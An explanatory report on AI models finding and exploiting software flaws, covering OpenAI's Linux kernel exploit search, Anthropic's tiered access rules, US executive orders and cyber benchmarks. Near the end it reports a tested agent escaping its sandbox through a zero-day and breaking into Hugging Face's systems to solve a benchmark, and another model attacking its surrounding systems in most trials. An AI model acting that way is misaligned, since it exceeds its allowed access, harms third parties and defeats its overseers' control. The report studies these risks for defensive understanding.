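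Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities by then, so Anthropic withheld most of the details. For some of the hidden reports, it published a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that the company had the same document in April. Anthropic promised to release these reports within 135 days of telling the affected project.

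### Contestants at Microsoft

Microsoft was the only one of the four companies that did not donate model credits, but three people behind the winning system, Atlantis, listed it as an affiliation in their 2026 study of the contest. They are Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, and his teammates Cen Zhang and Dongkwan Kim. Taesoo Kim also listed Georgia Tech, where the other two did most of their work on the study. The affiliations don't show what the three do at Microsoft or whether the company uses any part of Atlantis.

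Before the final, Microsoft had begun using AI to look for flaws. In March 2025 it reported 20 vulnerabilities in three open-source bootloaders, the programs that start an operating system. Its researchers had found them with help from Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security work.

### OpenAI and Trail of Bits

OpenAI introduced a security agent called Aardvark in October 2025 and later renamed it Codex Security. Aardvark studied a project and wrote a threat model, a description of what the software has to protect and how an attacker might reach it. It then checked the code and each new change against that description, tried to trigger suspected flaws in an isolated environment, and proposed patches. The security company Penligent says Codex Security offers the same kinds of help within the tools developers already use.

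Codex Security is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider programme for defensive security. In June 2026 OpenAI added Patch the Planet, which it runs with Trail of Bits, the team that came second in the contest. Trail of Bits assigned its entire security research staff to the first phase. Two other security companies, HackerOne and Calif, help sort and report the findings.

According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), work on each project begins with a discussion of what its maintainers need. Engineers then look for flaws, confirm them, and write and test patches. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws. The first participants included Python, the programming language Go, and curl, which had also appeared in the contest's final. Penligent reports that more than 30 projects had signed up.

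At launch, Trail of Bits was working on 19 projects, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex and a security model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. The engineers had found hundreds of security issues and dozens of their patches were already in use. They had also built several tools, some of which do work that the contest left out:

- **Harnesses.** With the models' help, the engineers built a fuzzing laboratory with dozens of entry points for testing a program in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimates that the same work by hand would have taken at least several weeks.
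- **Variant analysis.** Like Big Sleep, this starts from old bugs. The system takes published vulnerabilities, searches other code for similar mistakes, and uses several agents to reject false alarms and duplicates before an engineer sees the results.
- **Differential testing.** Two programs that follow the same standard should respond to an input in the same way. If they don't, one of them may have a bug, even if neither crashes. The models wrote the code needed to run the programs side by side, which let the team get results in days instead of weeks or months.

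Trail of Bits engineers reviewed every security issue before sending it to a maintainer, because the models produced many false positives. The engineers reproduced each flaw, compared it with the project's documentation, removed duplicates and reconsidered its severity.

OpenAI also searched operating systems and browsers for vulnerabilities. Its researchers confirmed 34 in FreeBSD and found five exploitable ones in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. They caught three of those five within days of programmers introducing them. In Firefox, a model found a flaw during a safety evaluation, and the browser's developer, Mozilla, patched it two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin. OpenAI says the patch led five of the six registered Firefox entries to withdraw, so human contestants may have been relying on the same flaw.

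### The search of the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is an attractive target because so many computers run it, and several groups had already used AI to search it for flaws. InfoQ (2026) reported in April that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had found five confirmed vulnerabilities with Claude Code. In June, OpenAI had 24 working exploits for local privilege escalation. In this type of attack, someone with limited access to a machine, for example through an ordinary account or a compromised program, gains administrator (root) rights.

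OpenAI ran a much larger search in October 2026 and published the results on 4 November in *A thousand fewer paths to root*. The system worked through the kernel in stages. The table takes its descriptions of the stages from Leong's *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (2026) and its counts from Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026).

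| Stage | What the agents did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Chose the parts of the code most worth examining | A list of targets |
| Analysis | Read that code and reported suspicious logic | 2,308 possible flaws |
| Validation | Tried to reproduce each flaw in an isolated virtual machine | 1,724 reproduced |
| Exploitation | Tried to use the flaws to gain root | 1,169 working exploits |
| Comparison | Identified exploits that relied on the same flaw | 948 distinct flaws |
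| Patching | Drafted repairs for people to review | Proposed patches for all 948 |

The scouts saved money by keeping the more expensive agents away from unpromising code. The validation stage then removed about a quarter of the reports. Theori's RoboDuck had also limited its use of expensive steps, by first scoring bug candidates cheaply, and Anthropic does so by rating files.

The exploitation stage was the main difference from the contest, where a crash was enough. The agents had to gain root access on a standard version of Linux with its normal protections switched on. One of these protections loads the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory, so an attacker doesn't know which addresses to use. Some flaws helped an attacker only by revealing this information, and the system produced 291 demonstrations of such leaks.

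The comparison stage explains why press reports give different numbers of exploits. Radar Digital's more detailed account gives 1,169 exploits for 948 distinct flaws, while Leong writes of 948 working exploits. OpenAI's system also drafted nearly 1,000 patches, which Leong wrongly describes as fixed vulnerabilities. By the end of OpenAI's ten days of search and analysis, Linux's developers had accepted fixes for 61 of the flaws, and some of those fixes came from the developers' own work.

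People reviewed the findings and proposed patches before OpenAI sent them to the maintainers, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). The Axios report says the model, called GPT-6 Cyber, also found 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox.

OpenAI had run a similar search in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 166 distinct flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The October search found almost six times as many at less than half the cost per flaw, even though developers had spent another three months improving the kernel. OpenAI concluded that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. The results are consistent with that, but the October search also cost more than twice as much in total, so some of the extra flaws may have come from searching longer or more widely.

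### Why $1,279 can't be compared with $152

The October search cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 for each of the 948 flaws, which Kovacs (2026) rounds to $1,280 in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. DARPA reported that the contest's systems cost an average of $152 per competition task, but this figure isn't directly comparable because it measures cost per task, not per flaw.

In calculating its average, DARPA counted even a correct verdict on someone else's report as a success, and probably included duplicates. OpenAI counted a flaw only once, and only if its system had built a working exploit for it. If OpenAI had counted every flaw it reproduced, the average cost of the same search would have been about $700 per flaw.

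The targets also differed. The contest's flaws were mostly planted, and the code already had harnesses, whereas OpenAI's system had to choose where to look in a very large program that experts had examined for decades.

The cost figures also cover different expenses. DARPA's includes cloud computing, while OpenAI's covers only the use of its model, at a price OpenAI set for a product it had not yet released. Neither includes staff time.

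A somewhat fairer comparison divides the teams' spending on models alone by the number of their accepted patches. That gives about $580 per patch for Theori, $950 for Team Atlanta and $1,100 for Trail of Bits. These amounts are much closer to OpenAI's $1,279, and OpenAI's system also had to produce an exploit for every flaw. However, the contest's patches had already passed the organisers' tests, while most of OpenAI's were still waiting for the kernel's maintainers to accept them.

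## Why is the same skill treated as both a defence and a danger?

A maintainer who wants to fix a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it both have to find it first. The US government has therefore asked AI companies to test their models for this skill because of the risk it poses, and also to make it available to defenders. Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted their models' strongest hacking abilities to users they have vetted. Anthropic's researchers expect defenders to benefit more from these models in the long run, but accept that attackers could benefit more at first.

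### Where attack and defence separate

Defenders and attackers both begin by finding a mistake in the code and building an input that triggers it. The defender then repairs the mistake, while the attacker works out how to use it, for example to take control of the machine.

The finalists' systems in the AI Cyber Challenge looked for software flaws, as an attacker would, but then tried to fix them rather than use them in an attack.

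Turning a flaw into a working attack can be much harder than finding it. A crash shows that a program has gone wrong, but an attacker needs to control how it goes wrong, reliably and on somebody else's machine. Operating systems have built-in protections, and browsers run the code in web pages inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage the code can do. An attacker may need to combine several flaws to get past these protections. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview combined four in one browser exploit.

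Some flaws never become exploits. Mythos Preview found one in a virtual machine monitor, a program that cloud companies use to keep customers' software separate on a shared computer. A malicious customer could easily use the flaw to crash the computer, but the model failed to find a way to take control with it.

Anthropic's tests give a rough idea of the gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it in early 2026. Across about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and took full control of only ten programs. In a separate test on Firefox, the older Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

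OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in October produced about two working exploits for every three flaws it reproduced. The two companies' results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's agents chose promising code to examine and started with an ordinary account on the machine. But both suggest that building an exploit is becoming much easier for anyone who already knows of a flaw.

Finding and exploiting flaws also takes less expertise. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that would let them run their own code on another machine. They had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

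### Why a patch can help an attacker

Anyone who reads the wristband program's patch learns that older versions don't check the length of a name, and that a long name will probably trigger the flaw. Open-source projects publish their changes, often with an explanation. For commercial software, an attacker can find the changes by comparing the program before and after an update.

Once a fix is released, a hospital that hasn't installed it is in more danger than before, because the flaw is no longer secret. Security researchers call this an N-day vulnerability, a publicly known flaw that many users haven't patched. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could write exploits for N-days as well as zero-days.

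The contest had already shown that models are good at finding the mistakes that a code change introduces. An attacker uses much the same skill to study a patch and find the mistake it fixed.

Defenders can't avoid this problem by keeping patches secret, because users need them. They can only shorten the time between publishing a patch and getting it installed. The faster a model can write an exploit, the less time they have.

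### How official wording changed

Governments have long had rules for dual-use technologies such as lasers and sensors, which have both civilian and military applications. Software that finds vulnerabilities is a difficult case because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it.

In July 2023, weeks before the White House announced the AI Cyber Challenge, seven AI companies, including all four that later supported the contest, agreed to voluntary commitments. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies would test how their models could help people find vulnerabilities, exploit them or carry out attacks. The document adds that such abilities "could also have useful defensive applications" and might be appropriate to include in a product.

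The same list covered chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and bias. Only the entry on cyber capabilities included a reminder that the ability might be worth having. Elsewhere in the document, the companies promised to develop AI to help with major problems, including cyber threats. The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

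In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It defined "dual-use foundation models" as large, general-purpose models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such risks were evading human control, making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation".

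This wording mentions finding flaws together with exploiting them, as a means of attack, so it doesn't treat finding flaws as dangerous in itself. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block harmful uses. In another section, the order directed the defence and homeland security departments to run pilot projects that used AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in government systems.

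President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. He issued his own order on the subject, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The new order focuses on cybersecurity and has two main parts. The first is a clearinghouse, in which the government and companies coordinate their searches for vulnerabilities, check the results, and decide which patches are most urgent. The Treasury leads it, working with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Without coordination, several companies may search the same code and send its maintainers duplicate reports.

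The second part is a voluntary review of new models. Agencies had 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and the government can help choose those partners. The order says none of this authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

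An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Trump declined to sign it less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned it would hold back innovation, and the shorter period was the only substantive change. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien) that short deadlines had already prevented outside evaluators from reaching firm conclusions about some models.

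### What came of the 2026 order

The clearinghouse was due by 2 July, and the administration launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said the programme was already collecting vulnerabilities from several industries, ranking them and coordinating scans to verify them. But the White House gave no figures for how many flaws the programme had received or helped to fix.

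Gold Eagle can't order a company to repair anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration hadn't announced which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Data protection matters because a central list of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to an attacker. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the same risk and noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

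Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that security experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would still be useful because AI can now produce far more findings than most security teams can handle.

The administration finished the framework for reviewing models in August, but only participating companies can see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government would store the models in high-security environments, keep detailed logs of who used them, and involve officials from several agencies in each review. It was unclear who would count as a trusted partner and whether any foreign governments would qualify. The White House still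 hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

One reason to keep the test itself secret is that developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on it. But the threshold and the rules are secret too, so outsiders can't tell which models the government has reviewed or whether a review has changed how a company released one.

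It is also unclear how voluntary the scheme is. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if a major developer declines to take part, but notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The possibility of such an order gives companies a good reason to cooperate with the review. Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether officials might use early access to win concessions from developers.

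On 4 October Trump announced another body, a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out that CISA had no visible role in it, although the June order had given the agency a part in the clearinghouse and the review.

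### Training a model for defence

Developers can also favour defenders more directly, for example through what they train a model to do. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, Anthropic had a small research team improve the model's ability to find vulnerabilities in code, patch them, and test the security of simulated networks. The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as training the model in advanced exploitation or malware writing, according to Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025).

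The company cited the results of the AI Cyber Challenge and criminals' use of Claude as reasons for the decision. One criminal had used Claude to run a large data-extortion scheme that would once have required a team. Another user, whose behaviour resembled that of Chinese state hackers, had used it in operations against telecommunications companies.

The training probably helped defenders, but it couldn't make the model useful only to them, because attackers also need to find flaws. A model that is better at finding flaws gives attackers more of them to work on, even if they have to write the exploits without its help.

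Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. The ability came from improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at writing patches. Even if a developer doesn't teach exploitation directly, a model that understands a program well enough to repair it reliably will probably understand how to attack it too. After Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic therefore relied more on controlling who could use these abilities.

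### Choosing who gets access

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it offered the model to a limited group instead of the public. Fortune (2026) listed Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the first companies to receive it. They could use it for defensive work and were to share what they learned. Anthropic worried that the model would make large AI-driven attacks more likely that year, and wanted defenders to start fixing flaws before other developers released similar models.

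OpenAI, which already had a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, took a similar step on 30 April. It limited its security model GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to the security website AppSec Santa (2026). The site quoted a TechCrunch headline about OpenAI's earlier criticism of Anthropic for restricting Mythos.

Anthropic then widened access in stages. It let Enterprise customers scan their own code with a later model, Claude Mythos 5, and offered $35 million in credits to groups that secure open-source software (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). It released the next version as Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which are the same model except that Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users (Liu, *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*). Anthropic was now limiting what most people could do with the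 model instead of withholding it from them.

People outside the vetting scheme, called the Cyber Verification Program, can still use Claude to review code, find vulnerabilities in their own software and patch known problems, according to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The safeguards may interrupt them if they try to analyse malware or confirm that an exploit works, but they can apply for one of three levels of access for this kind of work. The table gives the terms in early December 2026, from the current version of that document.

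| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Writing exploits, authorised tests that imitate attackers | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids and bank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
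| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The access levels closely match the steps an attacker takes. Anyone can look for flaws in their own code, a verified defender can confirm that a flaw is real, and only a vetted organisation can use the model to develop exploits. Anthropic reviews every new application for the top level with the US government. For current models, members of Project Glasswing move to that level without a new review.

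Applicants for Red Team Access have to show that attacking systems is part of their legitimate work. An in-house team, for example, must confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. It must also give evidence of its skill, such as professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report. Individuals who apply for Defense Access need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

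Some uses remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage. By default, Anthropic keeps members' data to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Members must also protect their accounts, because anyone who stole one would get the looser safeguards. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived access keys.

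Anthropic can refuse applicants even if they pass the identity check. It considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Members need separate approval before using their access to do security work for clients.

Even with these rules, Anthropic still has to tell good uses from bad. A request to find flaws in an open-source library looks the same whether it comes from the library's maintainer or from someone planning to attack its users, because both can download the code. Anthropic therefore examines patterns across an organisation's use of Claude as well as individual requests. These patterns may show that someone is using an account to search code from many unrelated projects, but honest security researchers do that too.

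### Do defenders gain more?

Carlini and colleagues base their optimism partly on the history of fuzzing. When programmers began fuzzing on a large scale, some people feared that attackers would use it to find more flaws. Attackers did, but fuzzing also became a standard part of defence. The researchers expect the same of language models, after a difficult transition.

The comparison with fuzzing is encouraging but incomplete. A fuzzer produces inputs that crash a program, but turning one into an exploit still takes a skilled person. The new models can do that work too, and they can write patches, which a fuzzer can't, so they help both attackers and defenders more than fuzzing did.

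Defenders also have the advantage of being able to search code before they release it, whereas attackers usually have to wait until afterwards. If developers routinely did these searches as they wrote software, fewer flaws would reach users. One repair can also stop many attackers at once, as may have happened to the teams that planned to attack Firefox at Pwn2Own but withdrew.

Access to source code gives defenders only a limited advantage. In open-source projects, attackers can read the code too. A company that sells closed software can let a model read the source code, while attackers have only the compiled program, which is harder to understand. But Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could also produce exploits for closed-source software.

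Early access to a model gives defenders a lead only if they use the time to install repairs. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched very few of the flaws the model had found. Someone who searches the code later can still find any unrepaired flaw, and may have a similar model by then.

Anthropic explains that repair is also the harder task for a model, because the model often has to infer from the code what the program should do. In a preliminary test, Claude judged only 15% of Sonnet 4.5's patches to be equivalent to those written by people. The result probably understates the model's ability, because a flaw can have several correct fixes. An attacker's task is still simpler to check, because an exploit either works or it doesn't, and a side effect that would make a patch unacceptable may not matter to an attacker.

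Many attackers don't need a new flaw. In the response by Rosen and O'Brien, Christopher Covino of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out that unpatched software, weak passwords and badly configured systems are common in large networks, especially at hospitals, schools and public utilities. AI agents could automatically exploit these weaknesses on a large scale. Covino's colleague Jam Kraprayoon adds that a hospital with a small security team won't become safer by getting a powerful model unless somebody also adapts the model to the hospital's work.

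Restricting access can slow defenders too. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards still sometimes block approved users' permitted work, and that high demand has delayed decisions on Red Team Access. Independent researchers can get only Defense Access, so they can use Claude to confirm a flaw but not to develop an exploit that might persuade a doubtful maintainer to treat it as urgent.

The restrictions will also matter less as the tools spread, because attackers can use the finalists' published systems too. The danger is probably modest, since those systems weren't built to write exploits and relied mostly on commercial models, whose developers can refuse requests or close accounts. But an attacker could replace those models with an open one that no company can control in this way.

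Newer search methods are even harder to keep from attackers, because a method as simple as Anthropic's leaves little to keep secret. Almost all the skill is in the model, so restricting that model protects people only until another developer releases an equally capable one that is easier to obtain.

Attackers have already started to benefit. Davis Wright Tremaine cites a 2026 announcement by Google's threat researchers that they had caught an attacker exploiting an unpublished vulnerability with an AI-developed technique for the first time. It also cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by groups using AI rose 89% in a year. CrowdStrike's figure is weaker evidence, because it would rise if existing groups adopted AI, even if their attacks were no more successful than before.

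Anthropic sells the models whose benefits it predicts, so it has a commercial interest in its long-term forecast. The forecast is most convincing for software such as web browsers, whose developers can afford to search every change for flaws and can send fixes to users automatically. It is much less convincing for a hospital whose equipment runs an old copy of an open-source library. The library's maintainers may fix a flaw within a day, but attackers can then use the patch to locate the flaw, and the hospital may not install the patch for months.

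## How do developers measure hacking skill, and did the competition cause it?

AI developers test their models' hacking skill with puzzles, old flaws in real software and simulated company networks. Scores have risen so fast that some of these tests no longer distinguish the best models. In September 2026 OpenAI gave a model its highest cyber risk rating for the first time. The companies had promised this testing before the White House announced the AI Cyber Challenge, so the contest didn't start it. But the contest did give Google a target for its research and Anthropic evidence that the subject was urgent.

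### Capture-the-flag puzzles

The simplest tests use puzzles from hacking competitions. Each puzzle's author hides a short piece of text, called the flag, where only someone who breaks the program's security can read it. A contestant solves the puzzle by submitting the right text, so a computer can mark the answers.

*Cybench* (2024) is a set of 40 such puzzles. In one, Claude had to find malware in recorded network traffic, then decompile and decrypt it. Claude took 38 minutes, and Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would have needed at least an hour.

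Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, solved 35.9% of the puzzles when it had ten attempts at each. Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% that autumn. By April 2026 both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had perfect scores, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, published with the model.) Anthropic no longer considers the test informative about its best models.

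The puzzles were a poor measure of a model's ability to attack real software, even before models solved them all. A puzzle is usually small and designed to have a solution, while a real program can have millions of lines and no usable flaw. A model can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with security. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* reported that Claude finished in the top 3% of a large student contest in 2025, but failed in another because of an animation of fish swimming across the screen, which a person would have stopped by pressing two keys.

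### Reproducing known flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 1,507 flaws in real software, which OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 projects and maintainers had since fixed. The model receives the code from before the fix and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. For the wristband program, the model might read that the code copies a patient's name without checking its length, and would have to write a file that crashes the program.

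The input must crash the old version but not the patched one. Large programs often have several flaws, so an input that crashes both versions has probably triggered a different flaw.

In 2025 the best combinations of model and software solved about 20% of the tasks. GPT-5's success rate rose from 7.7% to 22.0% when Wang and colleagues let it reason at length before answering. By April 2026, with one attempt per flaw, Opus 4.6 reproduced 67% of the flaws and Mythos Preview 83%, according to *Section 3*.

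The description that CyberGym gives the model usually includes the flaw's type, cause and approximate location, so somebody has already done much of the searching. Mythos Preview's score therefore doesn't mean that it can find 83% of the flaws in a program. CyberGym has a harder setting without the description, but the headline scores don't use it. The test also covers only memory flaws in C and C++ programs, because sanitizers can detect those reliably.

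Another problem is that a model may have read about an old flaw during training. In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared results on older and recent flaws and found no strong effect of this kind. Carlini and colleagues were more worried by 2026, partly because Mythos Preview had referred to published instructions when they asked it to exploit certain old Linux flaws. They turned to searching for zero-days, which no model can have memorised. But nobody has a complete list of the zero-days in a program, so these searches can't show how many a model missed.

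### Why the number of attempts matters

In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of CyberGym flaws with one attempt at each and a $2 limit on model use. With thirty attempts at each and no limit, it reproduced 66.7% at least once. Thirty attempts cost about $45, or $1.50 each, so the gain probably came from repetition, not from spending more on each attempt.

The improvement is large, but it is much smaller than it would be if all the flaws were equally difficult. If each attempt at each flaw had a 28.9% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in thirty would be

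1 − (1 − 0.289)³⁰ ≈ 99.996%

The actual figure was 66.7%, so the model must have been able to reproduce some flaws fairly reliably and others hardly ever. Repeated attempts help most with flaws between these extremes. They helped even more with finding new flaws. Sonnet 4.5 found a new flaw in 5% of projects with a single attempt and in over 33% with thirty attempts.

The higher figures are more useful for judging danger, because an attacker can afford $45 and a sanitizer automatically separates the crashes from the failures. A bad patch, however, can pass every automatic check, so if a model writes thirty patches, somebody may have to read many of them to find a good one. A score that counts the best of many attempts is therefore a better measure of a model's value to an attacker than of its value to a maintainer.

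### Building exploits

In the tests that are hardest to interpret, the model must turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Anthropic built one such test from flaws that Opus 4.6 found in version 147 of Firefox and Mozilla then fixed. According to *Firefox 147*, an online description of the test, the model receives crashes in 50 categories and a copy of the browser's JavaScript engine to experiment on.

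Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in 250 attempts, five for each category, and gained partial control in another 29. Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred less formal attempts. This is a large improvement, but nearly all of Mythos Preview's exploits used the same two Firefox flaws, whichever crash it started from. When Anthropic removed those two, the model still did better than its predecessors, using four others. Carlini and colleagues also note that the test leaves out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so none of these exploits would have been enough to take over a user's computer.

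*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test from US universities and a German research institute. It contains 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 193 in the Linux kernel and 185 in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The model receives the code, a description of the flaw and a proof of vulnerability (PoV), and has two hours to build an exploit that runs its own code on a separate target machine. The target holds a flag that the model can read only by gaining privileges it shouldn't have. A second model then reads the record of the attempt to check that the exploit used the intended flaw.

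The table gives the number of tasks on which each model captured the flag, how many of those exploits used the intended flaw, and how many of these the model could repeat after the researchers switched on standard defences.

| Model | Captured the flag | Used the intended flaw | Repeated with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
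| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The second column of numbers is the official score, which suits a maintainer who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is. The first column is a better guide to danger, because an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. Models sometimes found a more useful flaw near the one they were studying. In a few cases they abandoned the intended flaw as hopeless and searched for another.

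A model may also score low for reasons other than a lack of skill. Opus 4.7 often stopped early after concluding that a flaw couldn't be exploited, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Scores also depend on the time allowed. When Anthropic allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still succeeding at new tasks well after two hours. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit.

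The comparison between companies isn't perfectly even. Wang, Schiller and colleagues report that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, but Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that every model had the same prompts. Anthropic also ran its own trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and used only Claude to judge which flaw each exploit had used. Claude's judgments were correct in 56 of 58 cases checked against human experts. In both mistakes, it accepted an exploit that had used the wrong flaw, so Mythos Preview's 157 may be slightly too high, but such small errors couldn't account for most of the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

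Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, whose team won DARPA's 2016 contest, built ExploitBench from 41 flaws in V8. It divides making an exploit into 16 steps and checks each one automatically, without a judge, so a model gets credit for partial progress. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 with 21 of the 41 flaws.

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. In May, all the models in the ExploitGym study together had solved only 239 of its 898 tasks, or 27%, even with the extra six-hour runs. OpenAI may have used different settings, but the increase is still large for four months.

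OpenAI doubted Astra's perfect score because the model might have seen the old flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a private version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 39.0% to Sol's 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop from 100%. But the private test is better evidence of what Astra can do with a flaw it hasn't seen before.

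Most of these scores also come from models with their safeguards switched off. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues restored OpenAI's normal filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task. The scores show what a vetted user, or a criminal who got round the filters, could do.

### Simulated networks

To steal a company's data, an attacker usually has to do more than exploit one program. So developers also test models in cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to find its own way from machine to machine. In autumn 2025, CyberScoop's *Anthropic touts safety, security improvements in Claude Sonnet 4.5* reported that Anthropic had run such tests with Carnegie Mellon University. Anthropic concluded that the model was still far from being able to carry out a whole attack mostly by itself.

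Just over a year later, a model could do this on a much harder network. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a range called Zero Energy, which imitates a company network and has no deliberately planted way in (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). On 2 December, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

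A real company would probably be harder to attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, the model's safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. Even so, luck can't explain 12 successes out of 12.

### A test that got out

Testing can be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym on models without their usual safeguards, in an environment with limited internet access. One of the agents found a zero-day in the software that supplied the environment with code packages, used it to escape, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), the agent did this to try to solve the benchmark.

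OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve its security. It also built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, in which the model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of trials and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Such incidents also affected Anthropic, which raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", explaining that reports of models' behaviour in cyber tests had made it less certain.

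### How the contest differed

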